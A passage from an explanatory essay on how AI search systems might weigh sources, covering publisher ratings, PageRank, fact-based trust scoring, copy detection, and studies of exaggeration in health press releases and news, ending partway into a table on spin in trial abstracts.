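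## The case for rating publishers, and the case for checking claims instead

A search about coffee and the heart returns some papers and reviews, but most of the pages come from newspapers, hospitals, coffee sellers and bloggers. A model has to decide how far to trust each one. One view is that it should go by who published the page. A publisher's rating is easy to use because a system can look it up before the model reads the page, and it applies even to a story that appeared an hour ago. The other view is that the model should check the claim instead, because good publishers sometimes print false claims and bad ones are often right.

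### Links as votes

The best-known automatic rating is PageRank, which Google's founders devised in the 1990s. It treats each link to a page as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page that has itself collected many votes. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares the method to a person who surfs the web at random, mostly following links but now and then jumping to some other page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this surfer would spend there. For a web of N pages,

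PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The chance of following a link is d, usually set at 0.85. If a newspaper's page has a rank of 0.02 and a blog's page has a rank of 0.0001, a link from the newspaper adds 200 times as much to p's rank as a link from the blog, if both pages have the same number of links.

The paper presents PageRank as a measure of "human interest and attention". The formula doesn't account for whether a page is true, and "Coffee protects your heart" may well attract more links than a careful account of the nurses' study.

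### Ratings by people

Human raters judge publishers by their practices. NewsGuard, an American company that sells ratings of news and information sites, has journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site gets 22 points for not regularly publishing false or egregiously misleading content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. It gets 12.5 points each for correcting errors and separating news from opinion, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The other 25 points are for openness about owners, advertising, editors and authors.

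Each criterion is pass or fail, which can produce odd totals. A site that fails the two largest criteria and passes the rest scores 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". A site can also lose the 12.5 points for corrections if raters find no sign that it publishes at least one correction a year. That makes sense for a daily newspaper, but it could penalise a cardiologist who posts once a month and has made no mistakes.

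Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that has reviewed more than 10,000 sources, requires its reviewers to read at least 10 headlines and five full stories from each source. According to its *Methodology*, they then give penalty points from 0 to 10 in four categories: failed fact checks (40% of the total), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). The fact-check score counts failures over five years, regardless of how many stories the source published. A newspaper that published 100,000 stories and left ten errors uncorrected gets the maximum penalty of 10, while a small site that no fact-checker has checked may get 0.

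Neither system was designed to choose between accounts of the same study. NewsGuard would mark a site down for citing research to support a false point, but it accepts headlines that are "buzzy" or slightly sensational as long as they generally don't misrepresent the facts. So a newspaper could score 100 and still print the headline "Coffee cuts people's risk of heart disease by 12%".

### Can a model recognise a respected site?

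A model may not need a list of ratings, because its training data contains a great deal about which organisations people respect. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this with 10,000 web domains whose PageRank scores ran from 0 to 9. Five open models, the largest of them Qwen3-32B, judged how authoritative the domains were, one at a time, in pairs or in lists of ten.

The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the domains in the same order as PageRank and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Qwen3-32B got the best result, 0.75, when scoring domains in pairs. Larger Qwen models generally did better than smaller ones, so the much larger models behind commercial assistants may do better still.

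Giving the models text from the websites mostly made their judgments worse. When Qwen3-32B scored lists of ten domains, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and for the smallest Qwen model it fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suspect that several long texts at once draw the model's attention to style. Text made less difference when the models judged one domain at a time, and it helped a lot when they compared two domains with similar PageRank scores. Qwen3-32B picked the higher-ranked domain in 37% of these pairs from the names alone, which is worse than chance, and in 73% with the text.

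Some of the disagreements count against PageRank. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a PageRank of 2 because few sites link to it, but Qwen3-32B gave it 9. For a question about schools in Xinjiang, the model's score is surely more sensible. The same model gave 6 to Baidu Tieba, a discussion forum with a PageRank of 0, probably because the brand is famous. A correlation of 0.75 therefore shows how closely a model's authority scores follow popularity, and a correlation of 1 would not be desirable.

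Yao and colleagues also tested whether authoritative sources lead to better answers. They wrote 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, including whether vitamin D prevents heart disease and cancer (the correct answer is no). For each question they collected ten documents from Bing. The model scored the sources from their web addresses alone, then answered using only the one, three or five highest-scoring documents.

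Qwen3-14B answered 58% of the questions correctly with all ten documents and 77% with only the most authoritative one. The five models gained 13 to 18 points at their best settings. With 120 questions, chance could move a single score by about eight points, but all five models improved. Choosing documents by relevance to the question lowered accuracy for four of the five. Authority is clearly useful for choosing between a hospital and an obscure lifestyle blog.

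The test favoured the filter, though, because its designers deliberately mixed well-linked sites with obscure ones and chose subjects on which obscure sites often spread misinformation. The coffee question is harder because the newspaper that dropped the word "nurses" may be the most authoritative site in the results, in which case a filter would keep its story and remove an accurate blog post by a statistician. A score for the whole newspaper also can't distinguish a story by a reporter who read the research paper from one pasted together from the press release.

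### Who rates the raters

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning. The scores don't change what the model writes, but they give the subscriber a reason to doubt an answer based on a bad source.

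The company, which profits if people distrust chatbots, reports in the same announcement that leading chatbots repeat false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news. A test by the American broadcaster NPR and two NewsGuard researchers was more reassuring. They wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots "did surprisingly well". The AI summaries above search results gave more cause for caution, though this varied by product.

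A more basic objection is that ratings contain political judgments. Media Bias/Fact Check builds them into its ten-point credibility score, which gives up to four points for factual reporting and up to three for being close to the political centre. An outlet with a "high" factual rating gets six points from these two categories if it is centrist, but only four if it is on the left or right. The factual rating should already reflect any errors that an outlet's politics might help to predict.

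NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical. According to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of political organisations, critics on the right accuse it of favouring traditional newspapers over conservative outlets, which NewsGuard denies. *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, attributes the low scores of small partisan sites to their lack of editorial practices and transparency. That is a good defence of how NewsGuard applies its criteria, but it doesn't settle whether transparency should be worth 25 points. A critic could reasonably object that disclosing an owner's name doesn't make a story true.

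The dispute has also reached the American government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has investigated NewsGuard over alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites. Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026), an article fiercely critical of the agency, reports that by April 2026 all the largest advertising groups had agreed not to use NewsGuard's ratings, some as a condition of a merger and the others to settle a case. Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) reports that NewsGuard sued in February, calling the investigation retaliation for its speech. NewsGuard was denied an immediate order against the FTC and has appealed. A developer that built one company's ratings into a model would be drawn into this dispute, even if most users asked about unrelated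 subjects such as coffee.

### Trust from facts

People who would rather check claims can point to a method from Google that needs neither links nor raters. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defines a website's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct. Rating the sites requires an estimate of which facts are correct, and that estimate comes from the sites themselves, so the system calculates the two in turn. It starts by assigning every site an accuracy of, say, 0.8. It uses these accuracies to estimate how probable each fact is, uses the facts to re-estimate the accuracies, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

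Suppose three websites describe the nurses' study. To keep the sums short, assume that each item has only two possible answers, which are equally likely at the start.

| Item | Heart charity | University | Coffee blog | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nurses | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 is 80% likely | 96% |
| Fall in the rate | 12% | 12% | 88% | 12% is 80% likely | 96% |
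| Study design | Cohort | No answer | Trial | Cohort is 50% likely | 84% |

A site with accuracy A multiplies the odds of its answer by A/(1 − A), which is 4 for every site in round 1. The charity and the university each multiply the odds of "5,000" by 4 and the blog divides them by 4, so the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. On the study design, the charity's and the blog's answers cancel out.

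Each site's new accuracy is the average probability of its answers. The university stays at 0.80, the charity drops to 0.70 because of the tie, and the blog drops to 0.30. In round 2, the charity's support therefore multiplies the odds of an answer by 2.3, while the blog's support makes an answer less likely, which breaks the tie in favour of "cohort". After this round, the charity's accuracy rises to 0.92 and the blog's falls to 0.08.

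Dong and colleagues applied a fuller version to 2.8 billion facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. They found almost no relation between trust scores and PageRank across 2,000 random websites, so popularity is evidently a poor guide to whether a site gets simple facts right. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of the web by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high trust scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

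The method's main limit is that it handles only simple facts. The software reduces a page to triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", and usually assumes that each item has one true value. "Coffee, lowers, heart disease" fits this form but omits the nurses, the interval and the word "may". A checker that works on such triples can't distinguish the press release from the news story.

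A site can also earn trust by getting easy facts right. Of the 100 sites the researchers checked by hand, 12 stated too few interesting facts. One example is a Hindi film site that gets credit mostly for stating that its films are in Hindi. Similarly, a coffee seller's blog could be right about thousands of brewing temperatures, but that would be little reason to believe what it says about heart disease.

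In earlier work, the Google team had found that its software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so *Knowledge-Based Trust* estimates the two kinds of error separately. An AI search system needs to do the same, so that it doesn't lower a journal's rating when a model misreads a hazard ratio of 0.88 as an 88% reduction.

The method works better when known facts are used to set each source's initial accuracy. Doing this with Freebase, a large database of facts, roughly halved the error in judging facts, although Freebase also supplied many of the test's answers. Publisher ratings could also provide the starting values. A system might start publishers that NewsGuard rates highly at 0.9 and unknown blogs at 0.6, then adjust both scores as it checks their claims, so the two approaches can be combined. Newer systems for language models also estimate reliability from how much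 sources contradict each other.

### Five copies of one press release

Checking claims by corroboration works only if the sources reached their conclusions separately. Suppose that five news sites print the press release about the nurses with small changes. A system can measure the strength of each story with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the story if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Say the ratio is 2. If the system treats the five stories as independent, it multiplies the ratios:

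2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Once the press release is out, the sites will reprint it whether or not coffee protects the heart. The first story has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each of the others has a ratio of 1, so their combined ratio is 2. A reader who initially gave the claim a 20% chance should raise that to 33%. A system that treated the copies as independent reports would raise it to 89%.

The Baidu system described earlier could make this mistake when it looks for outside evidence. If it searched for "coffee cuts heart disease" and found four more sites that agree, it might mark the claim as corroborated. Researchers have also tested whether repeating a claim makes language models more likely to accept it.

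*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how copying can defeat a majority vote. In its example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and only the first source gets all five right. Two of the other four copy from a third source, and these three form a majority, so voting gives the wrong employer for three of the scientists. Weighting the sources by accuracy makes the results worse if the system ignores the copying, because the sources that agree with each other look the most accurate.

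Their remedy is to count a copier as only part of a vote. If a site copies a statement with probability c, it contributes 1 − c votes instead of one. Suppose that four of the coffee sites copy the fifth, but each checks one statement in five independently, so c is 0.8. The five sites then have 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 votes. Raising 2 to the power 1.8 gives a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.5, compared with 2 if the four sites only copied and 32 if all five were independent.

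To do this, a system has to find out which sources copied from others. Shared mistakes are the best clue. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) give the example of a teacher who suspects two pupils of copying because they gave the same wrong answers in a quiz. If two independent sources are each wrong 20% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, they will both be right 64% of the time but give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), one shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by about 49, while a shared true value multiplies them by about 1.01.

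If all five coffee stories claim that the study included 50,000 nurses, they almost certainly have a common source. But *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this clue disappears when sites copy from a good source. Reprints of an accurate press release contain only true statements, so they look like accurate stories that reporters wrote independently. Several reporters might also have independently made the coffee stories' false claim that the study showed coffee "cuts" heart disease.

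The Google team had no copy detection that worked for billions of web pages, and left the problem open. Detecting copies is easier for a language model that has only ten pages to compare. It can look for the same quotation from the lead researcher, a link to the press release, or the phrase "in a statement". Rewriting removes some of these traces, and language models have made rewriting very easy. It is safer to count studies instead of pages. If every story is based on the same study of 5,000 nurses, there is only one piece of evidence. Even separate studies can share a flaw, since coffee drinkers may differ from other people in much the same way in all of them.

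### Leaving the weighing to the reader

Some people want the system to show provenance, meaning where each claim came from and who passed it on, and let the reader decide which source to believe. Berti-Equille and colleagues lean this way. They think it is a mistake to try to make everything on the web consistent, because people need to be able to express dissenting opinions, but they consider it essential to work out which sources depend on each other.

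An AI search system that checks claims might answer: "Five news sites report that coffee cuts heart disease. All five rely on one press release about one cohort study of nurses. I have not read the study." Readers of any political leaning can use this information without relying on a publisher rating, and they can check it more easily than a publisher score of 87 out of 100.

But readers often can't weigh the evidence themselves. *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) describes trust in a source as something people need when the source knows more than they do, and adds that a search for information begins with uncertainty about a subject the searcher doesn't understand well. Someone who has never heard of a cohort study won't learn much from being told that the coffee study was one. The system would have to add that such a study can't establish that coffee caused the lower rate, and it would then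 have started to weigh the evidence for the reader.

Readers are also short of time. A person who asks an assistant about coffee usually wants to avoid reading seven web pages, and a full history of every sentence would leave them with most of that work. Information about where a claim came from therefore helps most when it is brief and appears where it would change the reader's mind, for example "all five rely on one press release".

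An AI search system can't stay neutral, because it chooses which pages to retrieve, which to mention and how to word the finding. Even if it lets readers decide how much to trust a newspaper, it must still choose between writing "cuts" and "is associated with".

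## How much press releases and news exaggerate

When one search result says "is associated with" and another says "cuts" about the same finding, a model needs estimates of how often the stronger wording goes beyond the research and who usually adds it. A team at Cardiff University has made the most detailed measurements by comparing papers, press releases and news stories.

### What counts as exaggeration

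*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, and 668 national news stories about the same studies, with the original papers. Twenty leading British universities issued the releases in 2011. Each set of documents took three to four hours to compare. A second person checked about a quarter of the releases and a fifth of the stories, and the two readers agreed 91% of the time.

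The team looked for advice, causal claims and claims about humans that went beyond the paper's own. They sorted advice into four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader. For animal and laboratory studies, they noted whether the main statements made clear that the subjects were not human. A release about mice that referred to "patients" would count as exaggerated if the paper never mentioned people.

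For causal claims, the team used only observational studies, like the invented one of nurses and coffee, and rated statements on a seven-level scale. From lowest to highest, the levels are no statement, a statement that there is no relation, "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". A release or story counted as exaggerated if its headline or first two sentences made a claim that rated higher than the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion.

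In the coffee example, the paper's "associated with" is at level 3, the press release's "may cut" is at level 5 and the news story's "cuts" is at level 7, so both retellings exaggerate. The change from "nurses" to "people" wouldn't count as exaggeration, because none of the three measures covers it. This is a large omission, since Wührl and colleagues found a broader claim in about half of the reports they studied.

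### Three rounds of measurement

The Cardiff team repeated the work twice. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined 534 releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and 582 news stories, again from 2011. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) examined 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in 2014 and 2015, and this time two people read every document. Their replication study has almost the same title as the 2014 paper.

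| Exaggeration | Sample | Releases with it | Stories with it, after such a release | Stories with it, after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Cause | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Cause | Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Advice | Journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
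| Advice | Universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Animals to humans | Universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Animals to humans | Universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

The odds ratio compares the last two percentages. After exaggerated releases, 81 stories exaggerate for every 19 that don't, which gives odds of 4.3. After the other releases, the odds are 18 to 82, or 0.22. Dividing 4.3 by 0.22 gives an odds ratio of about 20. Exaggeration is 4.5 times as common after an exaggerated release (81% versus 18%), not 20 times.

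The results for causal claims vary little between samples. Around a quarter of press releases overstate causation. Four in five news stories about those releases also overstate it, compared with about one in five stories about other releases. Studies from other countries broadly agree. Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 129 releases and 185 stories that found the same strong link between exaggeration in releases and in news.

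The result for advice did not replicate. In the 2014–15 sample, stories contained exaggerated advice slightly more often when the press release did not, but the difference could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the measure is at fault. For example, if a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer might add that readers still shouldn't eat too much of it. This warning would be coded as exaggeration because the paper contains no advice, although the team wanted to catch advice to eat more chocolate.

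Claims about humans based on animal studies became less common, plausibly because of an agreement on openness that most of the universities in the sample signed from May 2014. The agreement committed them to mention animal research in their press releases. Some press officers had avoided mentioning animals so as not to draw attention to their university's laboratories. This specific rule may have achieved more than general appeals for accuracy, though the timing is the only evidence for that.

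### How much of the overstatement starts with the release

The 2011 university figures allow a rough estimate of how much causal overstatement reaches the news through press releases. The estimate starts with 100 stories about observational studies, of which 33 are assumed to follow a release that overstates cause.

- Of those 33 stories, 81% overstate cause, which makes about 27.
- Of the other 67, 18% overstate cause, which makes about 12.

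So about 39 of the 100 stories overstate cause, and 27 of those (69%) follow a release that already did. Sumner and colleagues measured the same overall rate, 39%, but this is a weak check because all the numbers come from the same stories.

The calculation assumes that exaggerated releases get as many stories each as other releases. Of the 261 stories, 92 (35%) followed an exaggerated release, and using 35% instead of 33% raises the two results only slightly, to 40% and 71%. With the 2014–15 figures, the calculation gives 34% of stories overstating cause, but Bratton and colleagues measured 49% (95% interval 37% to 61%), possibly because exaggerated releases attracted more stories each. The team's statistical adjustment for several stories about one release may also account for part of the gap.

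Saying that 69% of the overstated stories "trace to" the release also assumes that the release caused the overstatement. Some reporters would have written "cuts" whatever the release said. If 18% of the 33 stories would have overstated cause anyway, that accounts for 6 of the 27, and the releases caused only 21 of the 39 overstatements, or 54%. In that case, perfectly careful press releases would have reduced overstatement in the news from 39% to 18%.

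Even this lower figure relies on inferring cause from correlational data, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a reporter could make the same mistake independently. But reporters demonstrably rely on releases, often copying their quotations. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the causal claim in a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 releases. Each release received headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause, both, or neither. According to Bratton and colleagues, the trial showed a pattern similar to that in the observational studies.

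An AI search system often cannot correct an overstated news story by checking the press release. If the story follows an overstated release, the two will usually agree, and the system can only find out that both exaggerate by reading the paper.

### Coverage, caveats and outside experts

The evidence that exaggeration wins coverage is weak, though press officers might exaggerate because they believe it does. In the 2011 university sample, newspapers covered 57% of the releases that overstated cause and 50% of the others. The gap was 1 point in the 2014–15 sample and 17 points for the journals. Chance could explain each gap, but all three favour the exaggerated releases, and the intervals around them are wide enough to include a real advantage. The Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. But journal releases that exaggerated advice were covered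 less often than those that didn't, 34% against 53%.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of a release's wording from the effect of its subject, since a study of chocolate may attract both exaggeration and reporters. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment that separates them, in which trainee journalists chose stories from sets of releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices. The reasons they gave were mostly the appeal of the topic and the size of its audience.

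Caveats don't seem to put reporters off either. The 2016 study combined the university and journal releases from 2011 and looked for sentences warning that a study could not establish cause. Only 14% of releases about observational studies had one. Newspapers covered 63% of the releases with such a caveat and 47% of those without. That doesn't show that caveats attract reporters, because press officers may add them mainly when they already expect plenty of interest. When the release had a caveat, 46% of news stories included one, compared with 10% when it didn't. Since more than half of the stories left out a caveat that was in the release, a model that reads only the news will often miss it.

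A quotation from an outside expert is another possible sign of a careful story. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, combined the 2011 university sample with the Dutch one and found that the odds of causal exaggeration were 2.6 times as high in stories without such a quotation. The experts may have corrected the reporters, or reporters with time to make calls may be more careful in general. Either way, a model could use the quotation as a sign of reliability, but only about 7% of stories quoted an expert who wasn't already in the press release.

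In one of their examples, a press release and several news stories claimed that creative jobs protect people against Parkinson's disease. A reporter from the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* phoned one of the researchers, who said the news stories had not represented the paper quite correctly.

### Holding scientists to their press releases

It would be easy to blame press officers for all this, but Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to scientists, who usually help to draft a university's releases and approve them before they go out. In an editorial published with the 2014 study, *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre (2014) proposed to make scientists answer for a release much as they answer for a paper:

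- Every release should name the press officers and the scientists behind it, so that an exaggeration can damage their reputations.
- Journals should link each release to its paper and publish it as an appendix, where other scientists can see it.
- Journals should print letters and comments that criticise a release, as they do for papers.

Goldacre also mischievously suggested that a student with a free afternoon could use the Cardiff team's public data to name the worst offenders. A reader soon posted such an analysis in reply on the journal's website.

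Critics thought the proposal targeted the wrong people or too few of them. The science writer Ed Yong, quoted in the British magazine *The Psychologist*, argued that journalists should take all the blame for an error in their stories, wherever it began, because errors "are meant to end with us". Another reply to the editorial was that the problem shouldn't be treated purely as individual misconduct, because the pressures of modern academic life also produce it. In the 2016 study, journal releases exaggerated less than university releases, although scientists tend to have less say in journal releases, so involving scientists doesn't guarantee restraint. Goldacre could answer that the scientists involved in the university releases weren't named on them.

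Goldacre's second proposal, that every paper and its press release link to each other, would also help an AI search system. A model that found one could open the other and compare them without a second search. Later guides have mostly focused on wording and labels. Bossema and colleagues describe a British labelling system under which a release states whether the research has passed peer review, what type of study it was and whether its subjects were people, animals or cells. A model could read such a label more easily than work out the study design from a news story. In January 2026 a Japanese group published a *Press release guide for genomic research and medicine*, which it developed with members of the public.

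### The fall in 2015

Publicity about exaggeration may have changed what press offices do. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from January to June 2014 with releases from the same months of 2015, just after the first Cardiff study appeared. The researchers removed the dates from the documents so that raters wouldn't know which year each came from. The share of releases that overstated cause fell from 28% to 13%.

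This study used a more lenient scale. It counted only "can cause" and outright causal claims as overstatement, because readers in earlier research had not consistently ranked "might", "linked to" and "associated with" by strength. On this scale, the invented release's "may cut" is acceptable, but the news story's "cuts" is not. A developer who builds a test for exaggeration also has to choose a scale, and the choice can change the results considerably. For the 2011 university releases, the exaggeration rate is 33% on the original scale and 19% on the lenient one.

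The 2011 figure is also a reason to doubt that the publicity caused the fall. If the normal rate is about 19%, it may have been unusually high in 2014 and unusually low in 2015. The comparison used only 98 releases, and the intervals for the two years overlap (16% to 45% in 2014 and 6% to 25% in 2015). Press offices also changed staff, and other critics were scrutinising health news at the time. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used software to detect exaggerated causal claims. They also saw a decreasing pattern, and called for more research into its cause.

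Overstatement in the news fell less, from 30% of stories to 20%, and this drop could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues point out that a smaller drop should be expected. If about 70% of stories overstate causation after an overstated release and about 15% do so otherwise, halving the overstatement in releases would reduce the share of overstated stories from about 30% to 22%.

### Popular stories and first findings

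The Cardiff samples count every story equally, however many people read it. In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared*, Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked instead at the health stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015. The sample has 64 media articles about 50 papers, four of them on coffee or caffeine. Two reviewers with training in causal inference assessed each paper and its coverage, and a third made the final judgment.

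The reviewers judged the causal language too strong in 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles. They rated the evidence for causation as low or very low in 70% of the papers, and as high or very high in 6%. They found that 58% of the media articles misreported the study's question, results, treatment or population. Unlike the Cardiff team, they judged papers against the strength of the evidence, so they could detect overstatement in the papers themselves.

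The 48% is harder to interpret because the study's abstract describes it as language too strong for the evidence, while its results section describes it as language too strong given the wording of the paper. A separate comparison of the reviewers' ratings for language and evidence gave higher rates, 42% of papers and 67% of media articles. Haber and colleagues also warn against concluding that scientists or journalists in general mostly overstate their findings. The sample consists of stories people shared, and people may well share the most exaggerated ones.

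Exaggeration also varies by topic and outlet. Patro, Baruah and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the 2011 university data in *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media*, and found the most exaggeration in releases and stories about lifestyle and childhood. Some news outlets exaggerated in around 60% of their stories. This seems to support rating publishers, although an outlet's high rate may come partly from picking up a lot of exaggerated releases. Sumner and colleagues found that outlets were broadly similar in how much they added to the press release.

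Newspapers can also mislead by their choice of studies, even if they describe each one perfectly. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, started with 4,723 studies that linked a disease to a risk factor or biological marker and were later included in meta-analyses. Newspapers covered 13% of the first studies on a question but only 2.4% of the later ones.

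Newspapers covered 53 initial studies, all of which had found an effect, and none of the 174 initial studies that had found no effect. Later meta-analyses confirmed only 18 of the 53 findings (34%), compared with 56% of the follow-up studies that newspapers covered. A finding counted as confirmed if it was in the same direction as the meta-analysis result and no more than twice as large.

Newspapers almost never reported that a finding had failed to hold up. They had published 234 articles about the 35 first findings that did not hold up, but only four later articles reported that one had been refuted. All four concerned the same study, a 2003 paper on a gene and depression that had received 50 articles. In another case, 22 articles reported that people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had 70% more of a certain brain protein. Ten years later, a study found 19% less of it in part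 of the same brain region. Three newspapers covered the new study, including two that had covered the old one, but none mentioned the contradiction.

A search for a well-known finding may therefore return many accurate stories about a result that later research failed to support, and a model that treated their agreement as confirmation would be badly misled. For lifestyle risks, such as drinking coffee, newspapers instead covered first and later studies at similar rates (13% and 10%). But meta-analyses confirmed only about half of the lifestyle studies that made the news, so a model still needs a review to determine whether a particular study was confirmed.

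### Other fields, newer studies and digests

There is much less evidence outside health. Albergaria, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere*, examined 188 papers, 170 press releases and 272 newspaper articles from 1996 to 2024. Speculation that life exists beyond Earth appeared in 14% of the papers, 23% of the releases and 47% of the articles. Speculation about how much a result matters to the search for life was most common in releases, at 28%, compared with 24% of articles and 5% of papers, perhaps because it helps an institution to promote its work. These figures count speculation, which isn't quite the same as exaggeration, because a reporter can print an astronomer's guess about life on Mars, labelled as a guess, without distorting the paper.

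The only measurement from 2026 that resembles the Cardiff studies is much cruder. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) compared 61 university press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people with repeated head impacts, with the papers' abstracts. They gave 2 points to words such as "causes" and "reduces", 1 to words such as "linked" and "suggests", and 0 to words such as "associated", then averaged the points in each text. The release scored higher than the abstract in 64% of cases.

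The method ignores context, so "did not reduce" would score the same 2 points as "reduces". The release with the largest gap contained only one word from the list, worth 2 points. The 64% therefore can't be compared with the Cardiff team's 33% or used to tell whether exaggeration has become more common since 2011.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for explainer sites or newsletters, which AI search systems often find. The nearest figure is for a news site for German doctors, run by their official medical journal. According to Bratton and colleagues, 45% of its headlines made a stronger causal claim than the paper they reported on. Newsletters for lay readers may do no better than a site for doctors, but that is a guess, since some digest writers read the papers more carefully than a reporter on a deadline can.

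### The paper as the standard

All the Cardiff rates start from press releases, so they leave out stories that reporters found in other ways, and there may be many of these. In *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research*, 70% of papers with a release on EurekAlert!, a large American press release service, were covered in the United States, compared with 22% of papers without one. But far more papers had no such release, and they made up 209 of the 367 that were covered. Reporters may exaggerate those stories at a different rate.

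How much the news appears to exaggerate also depends on which part of the paper it is compared with. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) used software to analyse 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and news. Journalists tended to weaken findings from abstracts and overstate findings that the papers discussed in their limitations sections. This appears to contradict the Cardiff results, but the Cardiff team compared the opening claims of stories about correlational research, where there is plenty of room to exaggerate. The software compared findings of all kinds, and if a paper flatly states that a drug reduces deaths, a reporter can hardly make the claim stronger. A model therefore shouldn't correct for exaggeration by automatically toning down every news story.

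The larger problem is that the paper may misstate its own findings. Some papers are too cautious. The communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody told *Science News* that academic journals are deliberately very conservative in tone. A press release that is bolder than an overly cautious paper could be fair. Other papers overstate their findings, often through spin. In the 2020 study, Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of papers based on correlational evidence already made a causal claim. They left those papers out of their main comparison because a release that repeats such a claim doesn't exaggerate it further.

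Suppose every release about those papers repeats the claim, and a fifth of the releases about the other papers (roughly the average for 2014 and 2015) add one. Then 52 of every 100 releases make a causal claim that the evidence can't support. In 40 of them the claim comes from the paper, so a model couldn't detect the problem by checking the release against the paper.

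## How reliable papers are, and how well models read them

A model that opens the original paper avoids what press officers and reporters add. Its answer still depends on how the researchers described their results and how well the model reads that description.

### Spin in abstracts

Researchers have studied spin most closely in randomised trials. Trial planners normally name the main measurement, called the primary outcome, in advance, so readers can check whether the paper sticks to it. If chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on that outcome, the result is statistically non-significant and the trial has not shown that the treatment works, though its authors may still want to report good news.

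A 2010 study by Isabelle Boutron's team found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials that did not succeed on their primary outcome, according to *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) gives a range of 47% to 71% for these trials, depending on the field of medicine. Spin is less common in trials that succeeded on their primary outcome.

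Spin takes several forms. Authors may leave out an outcome that failed, or give most of the space to a minor one that succeeded. They may draw a conclusion their numbers don't support, or extend a result to patients they didn't study.

The table paraphrases a real abstract about two drugs for advanced breast cancer, next to a version that researchers rewrote to remove the spin.

| | Published abstract | Rewritten abstract |
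|---|---|---|
| Time until the cancer progressed | Drug A was as effective as drug B (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.14) | Drug A was not more effective than drug B (same numbers) |
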